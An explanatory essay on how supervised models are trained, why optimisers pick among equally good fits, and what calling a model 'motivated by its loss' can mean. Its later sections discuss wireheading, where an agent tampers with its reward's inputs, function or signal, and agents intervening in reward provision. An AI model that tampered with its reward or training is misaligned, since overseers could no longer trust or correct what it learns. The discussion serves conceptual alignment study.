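# In what sense a supervised model is motivated by its loss function

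## How a supervised model is trained

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a computer program improves by training on worked examples. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a target, which is the output the builders want, such as the label "cat". A training procedure adjusts the program until its outputs come close to the targets, in the hope that it will also give good outputs for inputs that were not among the examples. Image classifiers are trained this way. Language models are too, under a broad reading of "supervised learning", because in their first phase of training they predict the next piece of a text, and the targets come from the text itself.

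A loss function scores how far each output is from its target, and training lowers that score. Engineers often describe this process by saying that the model is trying to do something. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021) says that "the model tries to learn the conditional distribution" of labels given inputs. *Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a review chapter for particle physicists, says that the language model BERT "tries to predict" words that the training program has hidden. Taken literally, these descriptions mean that the model aims to match its data or to lower its loss.

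A finished model computes no loss when it is used. Someone who gives a photograph to a classifier doesn't supply the correct label, so there is nothing to compare the output against. Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, a documentation page for a popular library of language models, lists the loss as an optional part of what a text classifier returns. The page's example includes a loss because the caller passed labels along with the input. So saying that such a model "tries" to do something can't mean that it checks its loss while in use and corrects itself.

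### The model, the data and the loss

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Roberts and Yaida write it as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the list of parameters. In a neural network, the parameters are the strengths of the connections between many simple units, plus a threshold for each unit. A large network has billions of parameters. They start out random, so at first the output bears no relation to the data. A classifier's output is usually a list of probabilities, one for each possible label.

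The loss function takes the output and the target and returns a single number, lower for a better match. The obvious candidate counts mistakes: 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one. As Duarte and colleagues point out, that loss doesn't suit training by small adjustments, because it has no usable slope. Nudge a parameter slightly and the number of mistakes usually stays where it was, which leaves no hint about the direction to go. Classifiers therefore mostly use cross-entropy, which equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the target. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs 0.693 and 0.01 costs 4.605. (The unit is the nat, since the logarithm is the natural one.)

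The training data are a finite sample from the training distribution, which is the whole population of examples that the builders' collection method could have produced. The builders care about the average loss over that population, but they cannot compute it. They instead train the model to lower the average loss over the sample, and they hold back a separate test set to check whether the improvement carries over. An off-distribution input is of a kind that is rare or absent in the training distribution, such as a pencil sketch given to a classifier trained only on photographs. An ordinary test set comes from the same population as the training set and contains few or no such inputs, so the builders can infer little from a low loss on both sets about how the model will handle the sketch.

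### One training step

Training repeats a short cycle many times over. In outline:

```
output     = model(input, parameters)
loss       = loss_function(output, target)
gradient   = slope of the loss for each parameter
parameters = parameters - learning_rate * gradient
```

The first line is the forward pass, in which the network takes the input and outputs probabilities. The target appears only in the second line, as an input to the loss function. The tutorial code for PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, likewise passes the input to the model, and the target and the model's prediction to the loss function.

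The third line computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change for each parameter if that parameter rose slightly. It does this by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus from the loss back through the layers. In the fourth line, the optimiser changes the parameters. Gradient descent, the simplest optimiser, moves each parameter a small distance against its slope, scaled by the learning rate. Adam, a common alternative, uses running statistics of recent gradients to give each parameter its own step size. Most training runs estimate the gradient from a random batch of examples at each step, because using the entire training set every time would take too much computation.

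Roberts and Yaida explain why gradient descent should lower the training loss. For a small enough step, the change in the loss is approximately minus the learning rate times the sum of the squared slopes, and a sum of squares is never negative. This argument applies only to the training loss, so the loss on the test set can rise while the training loss falls.

The loss is part of the training program, along with the targets, the gradient and the optimiser. In each training step, the model receives an input, and the optimiser then slightly changes the model's parameters. The model never receives the target or the value of the loss as input. After training, engineers need only the model's function and final parameters to use it.

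### An input with two labels

Suppose that the same input turns up ten times in the training set. Seven copies carry the label A and three carry the label B, perhaps because the photograph is blurred and the annotators disagreed. Let p be the probability that the model gives to A. The mean cross-entropy over the ten copies is

L(p) = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

and a few values show its shape:

| Probability given to A | Loss on each A | Loss on each B | Mean over the ten |
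|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.55 | 0.598 | 0.799 | 0.658 |
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.605 | 1.389 |

The mean loss is lowest at p = 0.7, where its derivative, −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), is zero. The loss there is still above zero because the labels conflict, and no value of p gives a low loss on all ten copies. A model that gives A a probability of 0.99 has a slightly lower loss on seven copies but a much higher loss on the other three, and its mean loss is twice that of a model that gives A a probability of 0.5.

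A classifier with two labels typically computes an unbounded score z, the logit, and converts it into the probability of label A with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If z is the only parameter, training arrives at p = 0.7 by adjusting z. When z starts at 0, p starts at 0.5. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to z is p − 1 for a copy with label A and p for a copy with label B. The seven As therefore contribute −0.5 each and the three Bs contribute +0.5 each, so the average slope is −0.2, or 0.5 − 0.7.

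A step with a learning rate of 1 then moves the logit from 0 to 0.2. The probability p rises to about 0.55, and the mean loss drops from 0.693 to about 0.658. (Roberts and Yaida's formula predicts a drop of 0.2 squared, or 0.04, but the actual drop is 0.035 because the loss curve bends.) The slope is now only −0.15, so the second step is shorter and takes p to about 0.59. The steps keep shrinking until p is close to 0.7, where seven examples with slopes of −0.3 cancel three with slopes of +0.7. A learning rate of 20 would have moved p from 0.5 to 0.98 in the first step and raised the mean loss to about 1.22.

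### Why the frequencies win, errors included

Duarte and colleagues show that this result holds well beyond the example. Among all possible functions, the one with the lowest expected cross-entropy gives every label its conditional probability, meaning the share of cases with that input that carry that label. This is because cross-entropy is the sum of two parts. The first is the entropy of the labels, 0.611 in the example, which no model can change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and those in the data and is zero only when the two agree. At p = 0.5 the divergence is 0.082, and training has to remove only this part of the loss.

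This calculation uses the annotators' labels whether or not they are correct. If the blurred photograph shows an A and the three Bs are annotators' mistakes, the loss is still lowest at 0.7. A model that gave A a probability of 0.99 would be closer to the truth but have a higher loss.

The proportions of the labels matter in the same way. Duarte and colleagues note that physicists often train a classifier on equal numbers of signal and background events, even where real signal is very rare. Suppose such a classifier gives an event a 0.9 probability of being signal. If only one event in a thousand is signal in the experiment, and signal and background events otherwise look as they did in training, the probability by Bayes' theorem is a little under 0.01. The 0.9 was correct for the training distribution, which differs from the experiment's.

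Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) give some evidence in *Know When You're Wrong* that real models get near the frequencies. They took Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, and gave it supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific dataset. To measure its calibration error, they sorted the model's answers into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gap between the confidence and the share of correct answers in each group. The error fell from 0.163 to 0.034. This large improvement fits the theory, but the fine-tuning data covered the same seven benchmark tasks as the test, so the finding is about familiar kinds of question.

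Unlike the photograph in the ten-copy example, real photographs hardly ever repeat. If an input occurs once, with label A, the observed frequency of A is 100 per cent, and a flexible enough network can reach a training loss near zero by giving every training label a probability near 1. If the loss on new data then stays high, the network has overfitted. A common precaution is to monitor the loss on held-out data and end training when it stops falling.

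Useful frequencies have to come from pooling across similar inputs, and this pooling happens in the update. All inputs pass through the same parameters, so a change made in response to one photograph also shifts the output for others. In Roberts and Yaida's equation for a small step, the output for any given input changes by minus the learning rate times a sum over the training examples. Each term in the sum is a training example's error multiplied by a number that measures how strongly that example is coupled to the given input. They call the table of these couplings the neural tangent kernel. It depends on the network's design and current parameters, not on the loss function. This is a first sign that the loss alone doesn't determine which of several equally good fits a training run will reach.

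### Text that supplies its own targets

Next-token prediction has the same form. A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on machine learning, gives the example of a five-token chunk that yields four predictions, with the first four tokens as inputs and the last four as targets. Many writers call this self-supervised learning because no human has to label anything, and Duarte and colleagues put it under a separate heading. But the loss is the familiar one. At each position it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the training program averages it over positions.

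If passages of a certain kind continue with one word 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's probabilities have the same split. If the text repeats a popular mistake more often than its correction, the loss is lowest when the model gives the mistake the higher probability. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) says that a model with a low loss has to "cover" the reference distribution, because any continuation that occurs in the data but has a probability near zero in the model adds a large penalty.

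In running text, the token that is the target at one position is part of the input at the next. A causal mask keeps each target from influencing its own prediction by blocking every position from using later tokens. The model's prediction of the fourth token, for example, can depend only on the first three.

Generation is a separate loop with no targets and no loss. The program picks a token using the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The model is therefore continuing its own output, whereas in training it continued text from the data. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* describes how errors accumulate as a result. After enough errors, the generated passage can become an off-distribution input.

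Developers commonly apply reinforcement learning to a language model after pre-training (the first, broad phase) and supervised fine-tuning. A reward scores the model's output without supplying the right answer, so the training program has to let the model try various outputs and then make the well-rewarded ones more probable. In the ten-label example, if the model picks A with probability p and gets a reward of 1 whenever its pick matches the label, the expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest at p = 1. Training on the reward thus pushes the model towards answering A every time, whereas cross-entropy would leave p at 0.7. Xie and colleagues saw something like this in practice. Reinforcement learning on the same data made Qwen3-4B's confidence less reliable, which they attribute to the way it concentrates probability on high-reward answers. A supervised loss can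 have the same effect. The mean absolute error in the example is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p, which is also lowest at p = 1. Cross-entropy and some other losses, such as squared error, are lowest when the model's probabilities match the label frequencies, but this isn't true of every loss that uses targets.

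## How the optimiser chooses among models that fit equally well

A training set fixes the lowest-loss outputs only for the inputs it contains. A large network usually has many parameter settings that reach the same low loss but give different outputs on other inputs. The setting that a training run reaches depends on the optimiser, the starting parameters, the architecture (the network's design), any penalty added to the loss, and the order of the examples. Inductive bias is whatever makes training favour one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. Researchers often call the part that comes from the optimiser "implicit bias", because nobody wrote it into the loss.

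### Three perfect fits to one example

Two weights and one training example are enough to show the effect. The model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs and w₁ and w₂ are the weights. The training input is (1, 2), the target is 5, and the loss is half the squared error. The loss is zero everywhere on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, so infinitely many pairs of weights fit the example exactly.

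If gradient descent starts with weights (0, 0), the output is 0, which is 5 too low. The gradient is the error times the input, or (−5, −10). With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves the weights to (0.5, 1) and the output to 2.5. The second moves the weights to (0.75, 1.5) and the output to 3.75. Each step halves the error, and the weights approach (1, 2). They can't end anywhere else, because every gradient is a multiple of the training input, so every step points along (1, 2).

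Signed gradient descent is a simplified Adam that moves every weight up or down by the same fixed amount, whatever the size of its slope. Adam's separate step size for each weight evens out the steps in much the same way. From (0, 0) the two weights rise together, so the model fits the example when three times their common value is 5. With steps of 0.01, they end up alternating between 1.66 and 1.67. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) proves that Adam, started from zero, goes to a fit with equal-sized weights whenever one exists whose signs match the first step. This example meets that condition, if one leaves out the tiny constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero.

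If plain gradient descent starts at (2, −1) instead, the model's initial output on the training input is again 0, so the steps are the same as in the first run and lead to (3, 1).

| Training run | Final weights | Output on (1, 2) | Output on (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 5 | 0 |
| Signed gradient descent from (0, 0) | about (1.67, 1.67) | 5 | about 1.67 |
| Gradient descent from (2, −1) | (3, 1) | 5 | 5 |

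All three models have a training loss of zero (or as near as the step size allows), but they give three different answers on the new input (2, −1). Adding a multiple of (2, −1) to the weights doesn't change the output on the training input, but it changes the output on the new input by 5 times that multiple, so for every number there is a perfect fit that outputs it. Saying that these models "want" a low loss describes all three equally well, so it can't be used to predict what any of them will output on (2, −1).

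The couplings that Roberts and Yaida describe explain the three answers. In this model, the coupling between the inputs (1, 2) and (2, −1) under gradient descent is 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1), which is zero, so training on (1, 2) never changes the output on (2, −1). The model whose weights started at (2, −1) outputs 5 on that input both before and after training. Signed gradient descent does couple the two inputs, because it adds equal amounts to both weights, which raises the output on the new input by a third as much as on the training input.

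For linear models trained with squared loss, gradient descent generally goes to the perfect fit closest to its starting weights. *A Unified Approach to Controlling Implicit Regularization via Mirror Descent* (2023) traces this rule to work from the 1990s. If the weights start at zero, the closest perfect fit is the one with the shortest weight vector. In the example, signed gradient descent instead reaches the fit whose largest weight is as small as possible, which is 1.67, compared with 2 for gradient descent.

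### Design, penalties and the order of examples

The same example shows that architecture also affects which solution the optimiser reaches. Suppose the model stores each weight as the square of a parameter. It can still represent every linear function with non-negative weights, but the slope for each parameter now includes the parameter itself as a factor, so larger parameters grow faster. If both parameters start at 0.01 and gradient descent takes very small steps, the weights end near (0.02, 2.49), and the output on (2, −1) is about −2.46. The loss is again zero, with the same optimiser and training example as before.

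Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, discuss Power-propagation, a method that uses this trick to train networks in which most weights stay near zero. They argue that engineers could get the same effect without changing the model, by scaling each weight's step by a power of the weight's size. If so, the line between architecture and optimiser depends partly on how we choose to describe the training setup.

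A penalty changes the loss itself. The most common one, weight decay, adds a term that grows with the size of the weights. If the builders add 0.05 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss in the example, gradient descent ends near (0.98, 1.96) from any starting point, because the penalty slowly removes the part of the starting weights that fitting the training example doesn't change. The output on (2, −1) is then always 0. The fit is slightly worse, with an output of 4.90 on the training input.

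In a linear model with squared loss, gradient descent that starts from zero and runs until the fit is perfect reaches the same solution whatever the order of the examples. Wilson and colleagues show that small batches and momentum don't change that solution either. In a neural network, order can matter a great deal, and the optimiser affects how much. Pascanu and colleagues trained a small network on images of the handwritten digits 0 and 1, then only on 2 and 3, and so on through the pairs. With Adam, the final network was accurate only on the last pair. With Shampoo, an optimiser that accounts for how changing one weight affects the slopes for others, the network kept some of its accuracy on earlier pairs.

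### The maximum-margin result

Squared loss on a linear model has a minimum that training can reach, but cross-entropy often has none. If a linear classifier puts every training example on the correct side of its boundary, doubling all the weights lowers the loss and doesn't change the classifications. The weights therefore grow without limit during training, and only the direction in which they grow affects classification.

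*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that, under certain conditions, the weights of a linear model trained by gradient descent converge in direction to the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. This happens even though the loss has no term for that distance. The theorem requires that a linear boundary separates the two classes perfectly, that the loss falls off exponentially for confident correct answers (as cross-entropy does), and that the learning rate is fixed and small enough.

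This happens because confident answers contribute so little to the gradient. Once the weights are large, an example with a score of 10 has about 22,000 times as much influence on the next step as an example with a score of 20. The examples nearest the boundary eventually supply almost the whole gradient, and the weights turn towards the direction that separates those examples best. The starting weights don't affect the final direction, because the weights eventually grow much larger than their starting values, whereas in the squared-loss example the starting point changed the answer from 0 to 5.

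The theorem is specific to the optimiser. When Soudry and colleagues ran Adam for two million passes over a small artificial dataset, the resulting model also classified every training example correctly, but its weights pointed in a different direction from the maximum-margin solution. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) reports that changing an optimiser's settings alone can alter its bias towards particular solutions.

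Convergence to the maximum-margin direction is also extremely slow. The loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, but the gap to that direction shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t. Halving the gap means squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million. Most real training runs stop long before converging, so the stopping time also affects which model results.

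Soudry and colleagues illustrate this with a convolutional network, a standard design for images, trained on the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs. Between the 50th and 4,000th pass through the training data, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003. The error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the loss on those images rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because the growing weights made the network's predictions more confident, including the wrong ones. Stopping training as soon as the held-out loss began to rise would have produced a less accurate network. The theorem doesn't cover this network, but the pattern is what you would expect from it.

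*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that a large margin is useful because standard bounds on test error are tighter for classifiers that have one. Those bounds apply only to new examples from the training distribution, so they don't cover inputs such as a pencil sketch shown to a classifier of photographs.

### Next-token prediction in a linear model

Text rarely meets the condition that each input has one correct label, because the same context often appears with different continuations. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) extends the analysis to this case. In its model, each context is represented by a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, and gradient descent trains only the final layer, which turns embeddings into logits for the next token.

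His result has two parts. For tokens that followed a context in the training data, gradient descent sets the differences between their logits to match the observed odds. If "doctor" followed 70% of the time and "lawyer" 30%, their logits differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, which is the label-frequency result again. For tokens that never followed the context, the right probability is zero, which no finite logits can produce. The weights therefore grow without limit, as in Soudry and colleagues' theorem, in the direction that maximises a margin between the tokens that occurred and those that didn't.

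The theorem assumes that the model can match every observed frequency exactly. Thrampoulidis shows that it can if the embeddings are linearly independent and have more dimensions than the data has distinct contexts. Language models don't meet this condition, because their embeddings have thousands of dimensions and they train on far more contexts. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the result might still hold in some of these cases. However, the theorem also assumes that the embeddings are fixed, and real training changes them.

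Models that match the frequencies perfectly can still differ in their logits, because adding the same amount to every logit for a context changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. *What does a language model model?*, an informal blog post from 2026, conjectures that gradient descent tends to produce larger logits on contexts like those in the training data than on bizarre ones. If that's right, the logits would carry some information about how familiar a context is, although the loss doesn't require this. The post presents the conjecture as an open question and gives no proof.

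### Beyond linear models

Soudry and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for deep networks, but only when training changes a single layer and, after some point, each unit stays either on or off for each training example. Ordinary training changes all layers at once. *Implicit bias of any algorithm* (2020) cites two analyses that go further, one by Chizat and Bach of networks with one hidden layer, and one by Lyu and Li of deep homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) studies the same class of network for two optimisers in current use.

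In a linear model, the weights are the function, so a result about which weights gradient descent reaches also describes how the model treats new inputs. In a deep network, as Soudry and colleagues point out, many different solutions can share the largest margin for a given parameter size, and it is unclear in general what a bias towards such parameters implies for the function. None of these theorems, including the extensions, predicts what a full-sized language model will output on an unfamiliar input, so evidence about that has to come from experiments.

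### Equal pre-training loss, unequal models

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, tested whether language models with equal loss are equally useful. They generated artificial text from a random grammar, which let them calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196. They then trained transformers, the design behind most language models, to fill in hidden tokens. To find out what a trained network had learned, they froze it and trained a linear classifier on its internal representations. The classifier had to identify part of each sentence's grammatical structure, at one position for task A and another for task B.

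| Model | Pre-training loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Transformer, training with an added objective meant to spoil the later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table is a hypothetical model whose only representation of a sentence is the list of correct probabilities. It has the best possible loss and the worst accuracy. A large enough transformer could implement it, and the loss alone doesn't prevent training from producing it, but ordinary training produced something more useful. Accuracy also kept rising with further training after the loss had levelled off, and larger models did better than smaller ones at almost the same loss.

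Liu and colleagues explain this by flatness. Cross-entropy on text stays above zero even at the best fit, as it did with the conflicting labels in the ten-copy example, so each batch still shifts the parameters. They prove that these shifts slowly move the parameters along the set of best fits towards flatter regions, where small changes in the parameters raise the loss less. The proof covers plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD, gradient descent on random batches) that starts at a best fit and has a learning rate close to zero. The networks in the experiment were trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam with weight decay, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. Their measurements fit the explanation, though. On a third task, the spoiled network was 5.5 percentage points less accurate, and the loss around its parameters curved more than twice as sharply.

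Liu and colleagues also give a small example in which two solutions to the same problem differ in flatness. The training text consists of strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, with one bracket hidden. A network can find the hidden bracket by counting, or equally well by memorising strings with the help of random features. They prove that the flattest solution uses counting. With a little further training, a network with that solution can measure the imbalance in random strings of brackets, most of which are unbalanced, unlike the training strings.

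I would not lean too heavily on flatness as a general account.

Pascanu and colleagues note that researchers still debate whether flatness is well defined, particularly for networks in which rescaling the weights changes the measured curvature but not the outputs. The experiments with artificial text show that models with equal loss can have different representations. Because those experiments used the same grammar throughout, they do not yet show how much two models' answers can differ on unfamiliar inputs.

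### Runs that differ only by chance

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) study that second problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified if the same design and training data can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with a more familiar failure, in which the training data reward the wrong pattern. In one set of skin images, doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they judged cancerous, and a network trained to diagnose the lesions came to rely on the ink. Any model with the lowest loss on such data would have to use the ink, so repeated training runs should all have the same fault, whereas repeated runs of an underspecified pipeline have different faults. To look for such differences, D'Amour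 and colleagues changed only arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the starting parameters. They found that performance on specially designed tests varied in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, starting each time from the same pre-trained copy. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

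On held-out MNLI sentence pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models agreed on 93.1% of the sentence pairs on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, which was built to detect reliance on shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "implies" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. It fails on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

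| Test | Lowest of 100 runs | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out MNLI pairs | 83.6% | 84.8% | about 84% |
| HANS: subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| HANS: prepositional phrases | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| HANS: passive sentences | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| HANS: all pairs where the word-overlap shortcut fails | 5% | 55% | 28% |

Guessing would score 50% on HANS, so most of the models leaned towards the shortcut, but to very different degrees. All 100 models failed on the passive sentences, so the data, design and pre-trained weights they shared were enough to determine that behaviour, and chance made almost no difference. On sentences with swapped subjects and objects, the models ranged from complete failure to moderate success despite these shared factors.

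Some variation between runs is just noise from a finite test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the smaller version of BERT on a paraphrase task. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 on the underlying distribution. For the larger version, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its variation was real. Test-set noise can't plausibly explain a range from 0% to 66%.

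The 100 BERT models also appear to have settled into distinct kinds of solution. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found the models that used sentence structure and those that used the shortcut in separate basins of the loss, low regions with higher loss between them. BERT is small by present standards, and the spread in current language models could be narrower or wider.

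### Adam, SGD and Muon

No single optimiser comes out best in comparisons on real networks. Wilson and colleagues argued in 2017 that Adam and similar methods generalise worse than SGD. They constructed a dataset in which one feature of each example equals its label (+1 or −1), two features are always 1, and the rest each occur in a single example. An optimiser that gives all features weights of equal size fits the training set perfectly, but on new examples the two constant features outweigh the informative one, so the model always predicts +1. SGD gives more weight to the informative feature, and the resulting model classifies every new example correctly unless negative examples heavily outnumber positive ones. SGD also did better on held-out data in their tests on four tasks in image classification, language modelling and parsing.

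*The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports nearly the opposite result. On six benchmark datasets with spurious correlations, meaning patterns that predict the label in training but not in general, networks trained with Adam did better than networks trained with SGD. The paper's explanation is that SGD leads networks to rely on the simplest features available, while Adam leads them to use a richer set. The two findings are compatible, because which optimiser does better on new inputs depends on the data. In Wilson and colleagues' dataset, the common, easily found feature is the right one and the rare features are distractions, whereas in a dataset with spurious correlations the simplest feature is often misleading.

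Muon, a newer optimiser, treats a layer's weights as a matrix and evens out the size of the update across the matrix's directions, much as signed gradient descent evens it out across single weights. The worked example has only one row of weights, and therefore only one such direction, so Muon would end near (1, 2), like gradient descent. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) makes the claim in its title. If correct, that claim would extend the argument about features to a third optimiser.

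Pascanu and colleagues want engineers to choose optimisers with such effects in mind, not just speed. In one test, small networks started from identical weights and learned three scrambled versions of a digit-recognition task in turn. The networks trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier versions and had lower-dimensional internal representations than those trained with SGD or AdamW. Pascanu and colleagues describe these tests as closer to thought experiments than to a proof. The networks also differed in final accuracy across the three versions, so the test doesn't compare models with equal loss.

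They consider two objections. The first is that changing the architecture could achieve whatever changing the optimiser can, as the squared parameters in the worked example suggest. They accept this, but reply that engineers who fine-tune a large pre-trained model can't redesign it, while they can still choose the optimiser. The second is that models should learn from data without built-in preferences. They reply that every training method has some bias, whether or not anyone chose it. The two-weight example supports this, since its one training point allowed any answer on (2, −1), yet each method produced a specific one.

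## What "motivated by its loss" can mean

Saying that the models in the two-weight example "wanted" a low loss didn't help predict their answers on a new input. A more exact version of the phrase might do better. Several exist, but they conflict even in simple cases.

### One clinician's labels

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to tell malignant skin lesions from harmless moles, using photographs labelled by one clinician. The clinician labels every photograph with a ruler in it as malignant and labels the rest correctly. Of the 200 photographs with a ruler, 150 show cancers and 50 show harmless moles. After training, a doctor gives the classifier a new photograph of a harmless mole beside a ruler.

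A classifier that gives "malignant" a probability of 0.99 on all 200 ruler photographs has a mean cross-entropy of 0.010 on them. A classifier that gives the true diagnosis a probability of 0.99 has a mean of about 1.16, because each of the 50 harmless moles labelled malignant has a loss of 4.605. Training therefore pushes the model towards the clinician's habit rather than the true diagnosis. If those 50 photographs were missing from the training set, the two classifiers would have the same loss, and which one training produced would depend on inductive bias.

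The clinician is invented, but rulers do affect real classifiers. *CAMEO* (2026), a paper on skin diagnosis, cites work by Bissoto and colleagues in which classifiers stayed accurate after the researchers removed the lesions from the images. The classifiers were probably relying on rulers, ink, hair and frame borders. *Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images* (2023) notes that pen marks and rulers, which often appear beside malignant lesions, had confounded a network approved as a medical device. In *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision* (2023), by contrast, a network trained on a different collection often relied on rulers when it classified a lesion as benign.

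### Four uses of the word "loss"

Alex Turner, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their builders intend), distinguishes four things people mean when they talk about a loss function. One is the physical computation, the code that runs in each training step and stores a number in the computer's memory. Another is the mathematical function that this code implements, which Soudry and colleagues' theorem describes. Turner accepts both uses.

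He would drop the use in which a loss function "represents" a goal, as when someone asks for a loss function that is aligned with writing good novels. He finds at least three different claims in that request:

- A model can get a low loss only if it has actually written a good novel.
- In some idealised version of the problem, the loss is lowest when the output is the kind of text found in good novels.
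- Training with this loss produces a model that people can easily prompt to write good novels.

The last claim doesn't follow from the other two, because the optimiser may never reach the model that the builders had in mind.

Turner makes the same complaint about two terms from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Outer alignment is a match between the loss function and what the programmers intend, and inner alignment is a match between the loss function and the objective that a trained model pursues, if it pursues one. Turner says that if someone told him a system had both, he wouldn't know what to look for in the code or in the network.

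The terms help to sort faults, but it's hard to see what they add when one can describe the two faults here without them. The clinician's labels make the loss penalise the right answer on 50 photographs, and no choice of optimiser would repair that. A network that relied on rulers despite correct labels would have a different fault, which more varied photographs might repair.

In the remaining use, the one in this section's title, the model cares about having a low loss. Turner gives two versions. In one, the model cares about keeping the value in the loss register low, and it selects plans by their expected effect on that value. The loss register is the place in memory where the training program stores the loss. In the other, the model cares about making predictions that match the labels that will later turn up, and it weighs errors against each other as the loss function does. Turner leaves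 room for further versions, and he accepts "motivated by loss" as shorthand if the speaker specifies the version.

The clause about weighing errors is needed because two models can both "want to match the data" and still give different answers. On the blurred photograph from the ten-copy example, a model that weighed errors by cross-entropy would give A a probability of 0.7, while a model that counted correct guesses would answer A every time.

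### Which fact about the world?

Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, makes a similar point about reinforcement learning in *Towards deconfusing wireheading and reward maximization*. He considers an agent whose own computer is part of the world it acts on. Several policies (ways of choosing actions) would then earn a high reward. The agent could do what the designers intended, rewrite the reward function, change the number in the register that holds the reward, or make a particular transistor misfire.

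Each of these policies promotes a different state of the world, and Gao argues that there is no separate "reward itself" for a policy to care about. Promoting any of these states helps get a policy selected by the training algorithm. But wanting to be selected is another preference about the world, and an agent with that preference has no special interest in reward.

Gao's later note, *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, separates three kinds of tampering. An agent can interfere with what the reward function observes, with the function itself, or with the signal the function sends to the training algorithm. He reserves "wireheading" for interference with the signal, which he considers about as close as an agent in the world can get to maximising reward. Turner addresses a separate question in *Reward is not the optimization target*, where he is mostly sceptical that training tends to produce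 agents that care about reward in any of these ways.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* reaches a related result for an idealised agent that must infer its goal from its observations. If the designers send a large reward because something in the world pleased them, the agent may conclude instead that sending the reward pleased them, and no observation can refute this. The skin classifier forms no hypotheses about what the hospital wanted, so the result doesn't transfer directly, but the same ambiguity arises. Someone who claims that the classifier cares about its loss could mean that it cares about the clinician's opinion, the entry in the label file, the code that compares the output with that entry, or the number that the code stores.

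The stored loss value is an odd candidate for what motivates a supervised model. In many reinforcement learning methods, the reward multiplies the update, so a false reward changes what the model learns. But the slope of the cross-entropy loss depends only on the model's probability and the label, so the training program can compute it without reading the stored value. If a fault overwrote that value with zero after each calculation, the engineers' charts would be wrong, but the parameters would change exactly as before. To affect its own training, a model would have to alter the labels or the code.

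### What was GPT-3 trained to predict?

Anyone who settles on "matching the labels" still has to say which labels, and for language models the answer is unclear. Daniel Kokotajlo raised this problem in an online post, *What exactly is GPT-3's base objective*. "Base objective" is Hubinger and colleagues' term for the criterion training uses to select among possible models. Kokotajlo asked what a failure of inner alignment would look like in GPT-3. Such a failure would presumably involve GPT-3 doing much worse by the base objective in some situation than it did in training, so the objective has to apply to text outside the training set.

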